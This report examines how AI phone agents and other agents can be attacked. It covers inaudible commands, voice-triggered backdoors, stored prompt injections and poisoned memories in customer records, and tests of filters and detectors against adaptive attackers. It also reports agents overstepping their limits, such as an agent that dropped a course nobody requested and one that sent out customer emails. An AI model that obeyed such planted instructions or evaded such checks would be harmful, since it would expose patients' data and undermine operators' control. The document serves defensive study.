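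Liu and colleagues tried inaudible commands on a Doubao AI smartphone while volunteers asked its assistant about the weather and a travel route. About 60% of the commands succeeded, and few of the 20 volunteers noticed anything. In a separate demonstration, an inaudible command made the assistant share the user's live location and text the link to the attacker. The assistant was software on the phone, so the command never crossed a phone line. The volunteer trial is better evidence than the 82% success rate that the researchers report for one of their ultrasonic methods in the main benchmark, because the benchmark was a digital simulation. It used no physical microphone to convert the sound, and the researchers don't explain how they modelled the conversion.

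The volunteers' trial used laboratory equipment, including a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. Some earlier attacks worked with ordinary loudspeakers, using frequencies just below ultrasound that most people don't notice. According to *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), older methods of this kind depend heavily on the particular device and surroundings, and they can't reliably reproduce a long, structured prompt. The paper presents a near-ultrasonic method designed to reproduce such prompts reliably on ordinary devices. But a command to change a phone number can be short, so the older methods might be good enough for that.

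For an outbound call, the practical difficulties are probably greater than the acoustic ones. The attacker needs a loudspeaker near the customer when the operator calls, and the command has to play at a point in the conversation where the agent might act on it. The customer may still hear the command, since many phones play a little of the microphone's signal back through the earpiece. Anyone who listens to a recording of the call may also hear it clearly, because the command has become ordinary speech inside the call.

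### Who mustn't notice

If the person who answers the phone is the attacker, he can say his command out loud, because the only other party to the call is software. He needs to hide it only from anyone who reviews the call afterwards.

How much a hidden sound helps an attacker get past reviewers who read the transcripts depends on the agent. In a cascaded agent, the command has to appear in the transcript, where a reviewer can read it. But a signal designed for an audio-language model may have no effect on the separate program that writes the operator's transcript. The reviewer might then read a question about a bill, followed by a change of address that nobody seems to have requested.

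The attacker may also prefer a prepared sound because it works more often. In the Aegis tests, callers who used ordinary speech got false data accepted in at most 18.8% of attempts, while AudioHijack's averages were 79% or higher. The two experiments used different models and goals, so nobody has measured this advantage directly. But a recipient with a downloadable copy of the agent's model has a reason to use hidden signals even when no other person is listening.

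A third party has a harder job, because the customer also hears the agent's answers. Hiding the sound doesn't help if the agent then says "I've changed your number" to a customer who didn't ask for that. An agent that reads changes back before saving them would expose many of these attacks. The attacker might avoid this by targeting the fields that a second model fills in after the call, since nobody reads those out to the customer, but none of these experiments tested that.

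A speaker-activated backdoor adds no sound to the call that anyone could notice. The attacker does have to hide the backdoor from the operator who tests the speech model before installing it. An operator who tries the model on its own staff will usually see normal transcripts, unless a staff member sounds like the target. Krčo and colleagues checked for this with the voices most similar to each target's. In their worst reported case for Whisper-medium, where the target was the actress Naomi Watts, similar voices triggered the backdoor in 10.9% of clips.

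## What happens after a false record is saved?

A false record can keep doing harm after the call ends, without further effort by the person who caused it. Suppose Joan Pike's sister gets the clinic's AI phone agent to replace Joan's mobile number with one ending in 0177. Suppose also that, on another call, a stranger gets the agent to add a note to Joan's file with an instruction for any model that reads it later to skip her identity check. The number is a false value, and the note is a stored injection. Both could affect the clinic's work over the next few weeks.

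| Who or what uses the file next | Effect of the false number | Possible effect of the saved instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The phone agent, on its next call | Calls the sister, who can cancel Joan's appointment | Skips the identity check for whoever answers |
| Another agent, which handles bills | Texts Joan's payment link to the sister | Discusses Joan's bill with a stranger |
| A receptionist | Rings 0177 and can't reach Joan | None if she ignores the note, but an AI assistant that summarises the file for her may follow it |
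| A rule that frees unconfirmed appointments | Gives Joan's slot away if nobody answers the reminders | None, because ordinary code doesn't follow instructions in a note |
| A monthly report | Counts Joan as a patient who doesn't respond | A false statement, if a language model writes the report from the files |

The false number affects everything that uses the phone field, including ordinary code. The damage from the note depends on what the model that reads it can do. The phone agent has only three tools, none of which can move money. But if the billing agent reads the same files and can issue refunds, a note written for it could produce a refund that the phone agent could not issue. An operator who judges the risk of add_note by the phone agent's tools alone will underestimate that risk.

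One false entry can also make the next one easier to add. If the clinic checks callers' identities by texting a code to the number on file, the sister can now pass as Joan on every later call, and Joan will fail the check.

### How a stranger's claim becomes the clinic's data

During the call, the new number was only a caller's claim. A receptionist who opens the file a week later finds 0177 in the same place and format as any other patient's number. Unless the clinic also saved where the number came from, she has no reason to doubt it.

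Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify prompt injections along nine dimensions, including whether the system treats the source as trusted and whether the attack changes what the agent retains for later tasks. They note that once a malicious rule is stored, it may return to the model as trusted guidance even though it came from an untrusted source. A defence that limits what untrusted text can make an agent do may then no longer apply. In the notation that Choi and colleagues use, an outsider's words enter the system as $D_U$, data that outsiders can influence, and come back as $D_T$, data the agent can trust.

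The clinic's agents have to rely on its files to do their work. If the clinic labeled everything in them as untrusted and the agents acted on that label, they couldn't remind patients of their appointments.

A customer record is also hard to place in researchers' categories. Chang and colleagues count an attack as modifying the agent if it aims to change stored memories, preferences, skills or configuration, but not if it changes only an outside resource. Joan's file is an outside resource, yet the next agent reads the note in it much as it would read its own memory. A test of agent memory could therefore miss this attack, and so could a test that ends with the first session. The researchers also checked nine existing benchmarks for pairs of attack properties, such as a hidden instruction that modifies the agent, and found that 19 of the 144 possible pairs never occurred. Their nine dimensions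 don't include whether an attack arrives as text or sound, but the researchers suggest this as an extension.

### Saved text that later steered an agent

All the tests of stored injection described here used text. The one closest to an AI phone agent's work involved Salesforce, which many companies use to store customer records. Its Web-to-Lead feature lets a company save what visitors enter in a website form as a sales lead. In SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, Eduard Kovacs describes how researchers at the security company Noma submitted a form containing instructions for Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. The agent then collected email addresses from the customer database and included them in a request to an outside server.

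Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025. It received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce had contributed to the problem by letting one of its trusted web domains expire, so an attacker could have registered it and received the stolen data there without arousing suspicion. Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates these fixes to 8 September and the public disclosure to 25 September.

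These fixes block data theft, but an instruction to change another customer's record wouldn't need to send anything to an outside address, so it might still work unless the agent refused it or lacked permission. Similar weaknesses have reappeared. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-summarized entry in a database of AI incidents, lists a finding by Capsule Security that attackers could extract company data through public forms connected to Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

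An outbound sales agent fills in the same kind of lead record from what it hears. Speech is probably a less reliable way to insert false text than a web form, because the form saves the attacker's text exactly, whereas a phone agent may mishear it or leave it out of a summary. If the operator attaches the full transcript to the lead, words left out of the summary still reach the record.

A stored note can also lead an agent to change a different record. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) give an example from a simulated university. A student asked an agent running GPT-5 nano, a small model, to add a philosophy course. The attacker had filled a review field in the course record with a note that looked like advice from the registrar. It claimed that the course clashed with a computer science course the student was already taking, which had to be dropped first. The agent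 dropped the computer science course, which the student had not requested, and then added philosophy. The researchers think the note worked partly because it resembled the agent's own instructions, which presented schedule changes as routine help.

Wang and colleagues' automated attacker wrote that note, and could revise each attack up to ten times after seeing how the previous version failed. On 21 test cases that the attacker hadn't trained on, at least one version succeeded in 17 cases against GPT-4o mini, 13 against GPT-5.1, nine against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one against Claude Opus 4.5. These cases also included coding and web browsing, so the figures aren't success rates for notes in records alone.

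Someone who leaves a note through a phone call has a harder task because they usually can't see how the next agent reacts and so can't improve the note. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first version of the note, without any revision, succeeded in six of the 21 cases.

### False memories

Some agents also keep a memory of past sessions as saved text, which they retrieve when it seems relevant. A clinic's phone agent might save that Joan prefers morning appointments. The saved text can come from anyone the agent has dealt with.

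Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested whether an ordinary user could corrupt an agent's memory for somebody else. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that save each request $q$ together with the reasoning $R_q$ that the agent used to answer it. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the $k$ most similar old ones and gives them to the model as examples:

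$$\{(q_1,R_{q_1}),\ldots,(q_k,R_{q_k}),\,q\}$$

The attacker asks about patient A and adds text that leads the agent to reason as if A's data were stored under patient B. The agent saves this faulty reasoning. The attacker then repeats the request, removing more of the added text each time, until the memory contains an ordinary question about A paired with reasoning that looks up B. When another user asks for A's prescriptions, the agent is likely to retrieve that example, follow its reasoning and return B's prescriptions.

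The researchers tested a shopping agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent that used two collections of real hospital records. On average, MINJA got its records into memory in 98.2% of cases and produced the faulty reasoning in 76.8%. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so current ones may resist better. The attack requires all users to share one memory. A clinic that kept a separate memory for each patient would stop a stranger from affecting Joan this way, but it would not stop a sister who had already passed as Joan.

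An attacker can also use an agent's shared memory to redirect money. d'Oleire Uquillas's *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit* summarises work by Princeton researchers on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can manage cryptocurrency. The attacker plants a false rule about where payments should go, and the agent saves it. When a different user requests a legitimate transfer days later, the agent sends the money to the attacker. The agent uses the same memory on Discord and X, so the rule can take effect on a platform where the attacker never wrote anything.

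The researchers tested four language models on more than 150 tasks and 500 attack cases. Even the strongest models followed the false memories more than half the time. Asking the user to confirm didn't help much, because the agent presented the attacker's address as the default. Confirmation could fail on a phone call for the same reason if the agent asks "Shall I text the number we have on file?" and Joan says yes, not knowing that the number has changed. Training the models to resist such attacks reduced the attacks' success rate to about 2%, but only on simpler tasks.

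Consumer assistants have a similar weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content, such as a document, could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models save invented facts about their user. The false memories could influence later conversations after the original document was gone. In another case that Chang and colleagues describe, the security researcher Johann Rehberger hid an instruction in an ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary had been helpful. Either answer caused it to save a malicious instruction, and the user had little reason to suspect anything.

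False memories can also multiply. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in something an agent read, then had the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. They built 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages, and tested agents with five memory systems. In 31 sequences, they first loaded the memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations.

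Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, in which a later session writes the instruction into new entries or existing harmless ones. For example, an agent may follow the instruction on Tuesday and save an account of what it did, then retrieve that account on Thursday instead of the original entry. All five systems they tested were vulnerable, to very different degrees. Tailoring the planted text to a particular memory system increased the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

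The researchers deliberately didn't save retrieved memories again at the end of each session, so the instruction couldn't spread by being recopied. A phone agent that copies the old notes it reads into its call summary would lack that protection.

### How would anyone notice?

The clinic's reminders now go to 0177, so Joan may not find out until she arrives for an appointment that the clinic has given to someone else. A notice to her old number might not reach her, since her sister has access to that phone. An email or letter a few days later would be more likely to reach her.

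Testing the agent on ordinary calls might not reveal the problem either, because an agent can do well on them and still follow a false record when it reads one. In the text experiments reported in *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly without poisoned memories. When poisoned memories were present, 55% to 67% of responses shifted towards the attacker's goal.

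A clinic might instead search its logs for unexpected tool calls. This would catch an agent that changed a neighbour's address during Joan's call, but not one that made the expected call to update_contact_details with a false number. Chang and colleagues point out that an attack can avoid checks on both the agent's actions and its results if it changes only the content of an expected action and lets the agent finish the user's task. In a text test, GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all 40 original attacks. The researchers then rewrote the cases so that each attack depended on a condition, concerned the user's own topic and changed only content, and seven of the 40 succeeded.

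Even when someone finds a wrong phone number, they will usually assume that the agent misheard it. That is reasonable, since transcription errors set off more than a quarter of the failed conversations that Ray and colleagues read, with no attacker involved. The share of saved phone numbers that are wrong can't be taken from this figure, because it covers only failed conversations. An operator can estimate its own error rate by comparing a random sample of recordings with the fields saved from them.

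Honest errors make tampering hard to recognise because there are probably many more of them. If honest mistakes make a share $h$ of saved entries wrong and tampering makes a further share $t$ wrong, then the chance that any particular wrong entry is the result of tampering is

$$\frac{t}{t+h}$$

If, for illustration, the rate of mishearing ($h$) is 3% and the rate of tampering ($t$) is 0.1%, attacks account for about 3% of wrong numbers. Staff who treated every wrong number as a mishearing would be right about 97% of the time but would miss every attack.

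The recording can often show what caused the false record. If the caller said 0188 and the file shows 0177, the agent misheard or made a mistake, or a hidden sound affected it. If the caller said 0177, the agent saved what it heard, and only Joan can tell the clinic that the number isn't hers. If the caller gave the agent orders, the clinic should suspect injection and check everything else the call changed. A transcript is less useful because it may contain the error the clinic is looking for.

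The same wrong number in several unrelated patients' files can also suggest tampering by an attacker who wants to receive their calls, since mishearing rarely causes this. A change that follows a failed identity check is also worth reviewing, as is a number that changes shortly before someone cancels the appointment. These signs are inferred from how the attacks work, and somebody still has to rule out innocent explanations, such as a parent who gives one number for three children.

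### What a repair needs

Besides putting the right number back in Joan's file, the clinic needs to know what the file contained before, which call changed it, what was said on that call, and what happened because of the change.

Many databases overwrite the old number when a new one arrives, so the clinic needs a history of changes to recover the old value. Restoring last week's backup would bring back Joan's number but also erase every correction other patients have made since. The old number may be out of date, so someone should confirm it with Joan through a route that doesn't depend on the disputed call.

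Each change to a record needs an identifier for the call that caused it, so that the clinic can find everything else that call changed and any other calls from the same number. The identifier is easy to lose when a second model fills in fields after the call, because the change then appears to come from the clinic's own software. The clinic also has to keep the recording long enough for somebody to discover the error, which could take many months if the patient attends once a year.

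The list of later actions is the hardest part to assemble. It includes messages sent to 0177, the appointment that went to another patient, and any report or outside company that received the number. The clinic can book a new appointment, but it can't take back a test result that the sister has already read.

A stored instruction creates more work because other entries may now contain it. Chang and colleagues warn that removing the original text may not stop its effects once the agent has stored a rule. Searching for the exact wording isn't enough, since a memory system may have reworded the instruction or kept only part of it. The clinic can instead trace which sessions read which entries. Let $T_0$ be everything that the bad call wrote. Then

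$$T_{n+1}=T_n\cup\{w:\text{a session that read an entry in }T_n\text{ wrote }w\}$$

and the clinic repeats this step until it finds nothing new. If the billing agent read the stranger's note on Tuesday and wrote a summary, the summary joins the list. If another agent read that summary on Thursday and changed an address, so does the address.

A person has to review the list because it will include some harmless entries, where an agent may have read the note and ignored it. The method also requires logs of what each session read, and an operator that logs only changes can't reconstruct these afterwards. During the review, the clinic should keep its agents from reading the suspect entries, because an agent could read the note again and make a new copy.

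Operators may need to check existing records even after a supplier fixes a flaw. According to Hackread, Salesforce customers were advised after ForcedLeak to check all their existing leads for unusual submissions. The fix changed where agents could send data, but it left any instructions already submitted through the forms in the database.

### The duty to keep personal data accurate

In the EU, the clinic also has a legal duty to correct Joan's file. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, and be able to show that they comply. The clinic bears this duty because it decides how the data is used, even if it rents the phone agent from another company.

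Under the "every reasonable step" standard, a false entry doesn't always break the law. A clinic that asked for a date of birth and got the correct one could argue that it acted reasonably, though a regulator might answer that a date of birth is a weak check for changing the number that receives medical messages. The clinic would have a much weaker case if it had ignored complaints or kept no history of changes.

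Joan has a right to correction under Article 16. The clinic normally has one month to respond, and can extend this by two months for complex requests. If she disputes the number, she can ask the clinic to restrict its use while it checks. Article 19 requires the clinic to report the correction to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To do this, the clinic needs much the same list of later actions as it would for a technical repair.

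Whether an entry is accurate depends partly on its purpose, so the clinic could correct the phone field and still keep the transcript of the sister's lie, with a note that the speaker wasn't Joan. But it can't keep recordings indefinitely, because the GDPR also forbids storing personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The clinic has to choose a retention period long enough to discover errors and be able to justify it.

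Tampering may also count as a personal data breach under the GDPR, whose definition includes a breach of security that leads to unlawful alteration of data. An attack can therefore qualify even if nobody steals anything. The clinic generally has to report a breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If a stranger talks the agent into skipping its identity check, the tampering fits the definition fairly well. It is less clear whether the sister's lie qualifies, because the clinic's security procedure worked as designed.

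An impostor can also make a request that the right to correction covers. Joan is entitled to have a wrong phone number replaced, and her sister asked for exactly that. Article 12 lets the clinic ask for more proof when it has reasonable doubts about who is making a request, but a caller who knows the patient's date of birth may not raise any doubts. Demanding a passport for every change would stop more impostors, but some patients with wrong numbers would give up before getting them corrected.

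## How well do filters and audio checks detect an attack?

Filters and audio checks catch many crude attacks, but attackers who adapt to a check can often get past it. None of the checks described here can determine whether a calm statement is true. Some detected more than 90% of attacks in their developers' own tests, but those tests used text or audio files, and nobody seems to have published detection rates for real telephone calls. Attacks are also probably rare, so even a check that detects 96% of them can produce ten false alerts for every real one.

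### Filters that read the transcript

The operator of a cascaded agent can pass each line of the transcript through a filter before the language model receives it. Developers usually train the filter on harmless messages and known attacks, and it then estimates the probability that each new message is an attack.

Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a filter for software that manages customer records. Salesforce claims high accuracy for the filter but gives no figures. Its developers used public collections of attacks, prompts from customer-record work and synthetic examples, some made by inserting harmful content into safe text. They describe six kinds of attack: giving the model a malicious role to play, overriding the system's rules, extracting its prompt, adding a string of random-looking characters, extracting personal data, and generating malicious code.

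A filter like this might flag the stranger who claims that the clinic's system has cancelled the identity check, because he is trying to override the rules. The role-playing category includes social engineering, so the filter might also flag an elaborate story from Joan Pike's sister. But it can't catch the sister if she just gives a false number, since Joan could truthfully say the same words.

Injected instructions can look harmless too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked four text filters: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. An automated search repeatedly rewrote each attack and received the filter's verdict and confidence score each time. The attack success rate was 71% against PIGuard and above 90% against the other three.

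One message that got past Protect AI Detector looked like a routine office note about a supposed new company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain file. It contained no obvious attempt to override anything, and Nasr and colleagues say filters can't flag such messages without also flagging many more harmless ones. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a defence.

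On a phone call, a transcript filter also depends on speech recognition, and a misheard word could hide an attack or make a harmless sentence look suspicious. If the agent uses an audio-language model, the filter may also miss a command hidden in the audio that doesn't appear in the separate transcript.

### Classifying the speech directly

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* describes a classifier that doesn't need a transcript. Researchers at the company Emvo built it on the encoder of Whisper-small, a speech recognition model. The encoder turns a clip into a series of vectors $e_1,\ldots,e_T$, each of which describes a short stretch of sound. The classifier averages them,

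$$h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t$$

and a small neural network converts $h$ into a probability that the clip is malicious. This takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card, while transcription continues in parallel, so the delay would be acceptable in conversation.

The developers like the averaging because it gives less weight to brief noises and more to whatever continues through the whole clip. But it may also give less weight to a short command in the middle of a long, harmless remark.

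Voice actors recorded 6,310 studio clips that averaged eight seconds. The developers set aside 947 of these for the final test, 300 malicious and 647 safe. The classifier caught 293 of the malicious clips and wrongly flagged one safe clip, which gives an accuracy of 99.16%, a miss rate of 2.33% and a false alarm rate of 0.15%.

Four of the seven missed clips had a lot of background noise, two lasted less than two seconds, and one used a kind of attack that wasn't in the training data. In the safe clip that the classifier flagged, two people talked over each other and one had a non-native accent. All of this is common on the phone. The developers acknowledge that they tested the classifier only on studio recordings in English, and that it may be much less accurate on telephone audio. They also didn't test it against attackers who adapt.

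The safe clips were probably too easy as well. The published safe examples include requests for the weather, a timer and a joke, while the malicious examples include requests for a password reset or a credit card number. A clinic's patients often ask for changes to their records, and those requests are much more like the malicious examples than the safe ones.

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) independently tested Emvo's classifier in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. They placed it in front of ten open-source audio-language models and attempted jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model produce harmful content it should refuse. The requests were in synthetic speech, and none involved changing stored data.

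| Attack | Success without the classifier | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Openly spoken jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful request inside a story | 37.6% | 16.2% |
| Harmful request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| Repeated tries with altered sound, such as a different pitch or added noise | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Repeated tries with a different voice, accent, emotion or language | 45.8% | 44.1% |

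Emvo's classifier stopped nearly all the openly spoken jailbreaks but made almost no difference when the attacker kept changing the voice. In that test, an attack counted as successful if any variation worked. Some variations also changed the language, and Emvo had trained the classifier only on English.

Adding the classifier raised the share of harmless requests refused from 17.1% to 30.7%. That increase of 13.6 percentage points is far larger than Emvo's false alarm rate of 0.15%, although harmless requests in a jailbreak benchmark may sound more suspicious than what most people say on the phone. Feng and colleagues also tried a defensive system prompt, which reduced the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, compared with 16.5% for the classifier. But with that prompt the models refused 46.1% of harmless requests, which is too many for an agent that answers a clinic's phone.

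### Looking for a second voice

Liu and colleagues designed a check against an attacker who plays a command while the user is talking. It separates the main speaker from the background sound and blocks the input if the background is loud enough to matter, its voice differs from the main speaker's, and its transcript contains meaningful speech. The check doesn't need an earlier recording of the user. This would help on outbound calls, where the operator often has no sample of the customer's voice.

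The check detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on how the attacker disguised the command. Averaged over the ten disguises, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 14%. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Disguise | Success without the check | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency sound | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
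| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| DolphinAttack, an ultrasonic method | 81.6% | 34.0% |

Commands in a foreign language, which are among the easiest to get through a phone line, still succeeded 29% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that detection worked especially well against DolphinAttack, with rates above 80% for several disguises. These rates seem inconsistent with the attack's success rate, because at most 20% of the attacks could have succeeded if the check had blocked 80% of them. The detection and success rates may come from different samples or settings.

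To measure false alarms, the researchers mixed harmless instructions with recorded background noise, using 200 samples for each place. The check flagged none at a station, 0.5% in street traffic, 1% on a bus and 1.5% in a park. It flagged 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. If a patient answers the phone in a busy family kitchen, the background noise may be more like that of the meeting room than that of the park. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged request, but admit this would be a nuisance.

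The check can also fail if the attacker plays a recording or a good clone of the user's voice. It offers no protection when the attacker is the person who answers, because there is no second voice to find. Liu and colleagues didn't test it on telephone audio, where noise suppression and the narrow frequency band may make the two voices harder to separate.

### Looking for a hidden signal

In the AudioHijack attack, Chen and colleagues altered a recording to make a model give a chosen response, also without adding a second voice. They tried several defences against it.

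They first put a warning in the model's prompt, with examples of harmless and injected inputs. The warning lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points for most of the attacker's goals. They then had the model compare its own response with the user's instruction and report any mismatch. This comparison caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless responses. It worked better when the response was openly malicious, but it missed nearly all the attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim it couldn't hear, because those responses looked ordinary. A false phone number might also look ordinary if the patient had called to change her number.

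Another defence relied on the fact that attack signals are often fragile. If someone hides part of an altered recording from the model, its output may change by a different amount than it would for a natural recording. Chen and colleagues measured this change as

$$D_{logit}=\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,m(x))+\mathrm{KL}(m(x)\,\|\,x)$$

where $x$ represents the model's scores for possible outputs, $m(x)$ represents its scores after part of the audio has been hidden, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A detector has to set a threshold on $D_{logit}$, and moving the threshold exchanges missed attacks for false alarms. At the point where the two error rates were equal, both were between 21% and 36%, depending on how much audio the researchers hid. The detector based on resampling and filtering did even worse, only a little better than chance.

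The most successful defence examined the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, which AudioHijack shifts towards the altered recording. The researchers calculated

$$D_{attn}=W_{data}-W_{ctx}$$

where $W_{data}$ is the attention on the recording and $W_{ctx}$ is the attention on the user's words, and trained a simple classifier on the difference. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alerts were correct. They then weakened the attack's pull on the model's attention, as an attacker who knew about the detector might do. The detector now caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's own success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

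Operators can use this detector only if they have access to the model's internal workings, which providers of closed models rarely offer. The detector also treats the recording and the user's words as separate inputs. A phone call mixes the two into one signal, so using the detector on calls would require redesigning how it compares them.

### Removing a backdoor from a speech model

Krčo and colleagues tried two defences against backdoors that make speech models misbehave when one particular person talks, though neither defence detects the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning is meant to remove it by training the model further on ordinary speech with correct transcripts. Voice anonymisation is meant to avoid triggering it by changing the speaker's voice before the model receives the sound.

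The table shows how often speech by the targets, the actors Dev Patel and Naomi Watts, still triggered the backdoor after clean fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on an unrelated speech collection, and separately on recordings from the collection the attacker had used, with or without the target's voice.

| Model and target | Before | Unrelated collection | Attacker's collection, without the target | Attacker's collection, with the target |
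|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor almost completely from Whisper. An operator that fine-tuned Whisper on its own calls, for example to improve accuracy, might therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there. In Qwen, an audio-language model, only fine-tuning on the target's own voice removed the backdoor for both actors. An operator that doesn't suspect an attack has no way to know whose voice to include. Only two targets were tested, so it's also unclear why the backdoor lasted so much longer for Watts than for the other actor.

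Fine-tuning only helps if it happens after the attacker has tampered with the model and the attacker doesn't also control the fine-tuning. The operator needs either the model's weights or a provider that allows customers to fine-tune the model.

The researchers tried two ways of anonymising speech. One alters the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. With this method, the target's speech triggered the backdoor in 3% to 13% of clips. The other transcribes the speech and regenerates it in a different voice, which reduced the rate to less than 1%.

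But when the attacker included anonymised speech from the target in the backdoor's training data, the rates rose to between 53% and 99%, even though the second method replaces the voice entirely. Anonymisation therefore works only if the attacker hasn't prepared for it. It also removes information a voice check needs to identify the speaker.

### Who is speaking, and from which number

Speaker verification compares a voice with an earlier recording of the customer. Synthetic-voice detection estimates whether a person or a machine produced the speech, and caller-ID authentication checks the number a call comes from. None of these methods determines whether the clinic should do what the speaker asks.

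The table shows the result each check would give in five situations at Joan's clinic if the checks never made mistakes and the clinic already had a recording of Joan's voice.

| Situation | Joan's voice? | Human voice? | Number on file? | Should the clinic agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan gives her new phone number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joan gets the agent to note a payment she never made | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
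| Joan's sister answers Joan's phone and gives a false number | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A carer authorised by Joan calls from her own phone to move an appointment | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joan can't speak after an operation and confirms her appointment through a speech device | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Joan passes every check in the first two situations, even though the clinic should agree to only one of her requests. Her carer makes a legitimate request but fails two checks. A clinic that refused every caller who failed a check would turn away some of the patients who most need help with their calls.

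Speaker verification could catch Joan's sister, whom a transcript filter would miss. But the clinic would first need a reliable recording of Joan, which Liu and colleagues consider impractical for agents that talk to many occasional users. They add that speaker verification often requires a set phrase, works poorly in noise and adds delay, and that an imitated voice can fool it. It also can't prevent a speaker-activated backdoor, because the backdoor takes effect when the right person speaks.

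Synthetic-voice detection could flag an automated attacker, such as the artificial callers researchers have used to test voice agents. It would also flag a legitimate call-screening assistant and miss any human caller who lies. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* describes how attackers can target these detectors.

Caller-ID authentication is useful mainly when somebody calls back, because it can show that the call really comes from Joan's number. But anyone who has Joan's phone, such as her sister, can also call from that number.

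### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and has the resources to get around it. They tested twelve defences for text models this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

One of these defences, Spotlighting, uses special markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1%. The researchers then used a search that repeatedly proposed new attacks, scored them and varied the better ones, which raised the success rate above 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

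They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every task. A defence that withstands an automated attack can therefore still fail against people, who will often be the attackers on a phone line.

There is already evidence that attackers can adapt to audio defences. Chen and colleagues evaded their own attention detector nearly a third of the time, and Krčo and colleagues restored a backdoor that anonymisation had suppressed. Speech also gives attackers more to vary than text does, because they can say the same words in another voice, accent or tone. Feng and colleagues made their most successful attack this way, and Emvo's classifier barely affected it. So high accuracy on a fixed set of clips is weak evidence that a detector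 will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

The success rates above 90% probably don't apply directly to phone calls. The automated search could make many attempts, and against the filters it received a confidence score after each one. An attacker who answers an outbound call hears only the agent's replies and may get just one conversation. A spoken attack also has to work after passing through the phone line and speech recognition.

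An attacker can get around some of these limits by testing recordings before the call. Emvo's classifier is free to download, so he can run his own copy, see the exact probability it gives each recording, and save the best one for the real call. A private detector would make this harder but wouldn't necessarily be safe. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, and it still failed against more than 90% of attacks when the search for attacks received its scores.

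### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose an operator makes 100,000 calls, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 96% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls. The 96% is the best detection result that Liu and colleagues report, and the other figures are assumptions. The detector would produce 96 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts would point to real attacks.

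In general, if a share $a$ of calls are attacks, and the detector catches a share $d$ of the attacks and flags a share $f$ of the honest calls, then the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{da}{da+f(1-a)}$$

When attacks are rare, this depends mostly on the false alarm rate. The next table varies that rate while keeping the same 100 attacks and 96% detection.

| False alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
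|---|---|---|
| 0.15%, as in Emvo's own test | 150 | 39% |
| 1%, assumed | 999 | 9% |
| 14%, as in the cafeteria | 13,986 | 0.7% |
| 35%, as in the meeting room | 34,965 | 0.3% |

The 0.15% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm among 647 safe clips. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.9%. Over 100,000 calls, that could mean about 30 to 900 false alerts, before telephone noise makes the detector less accurate.

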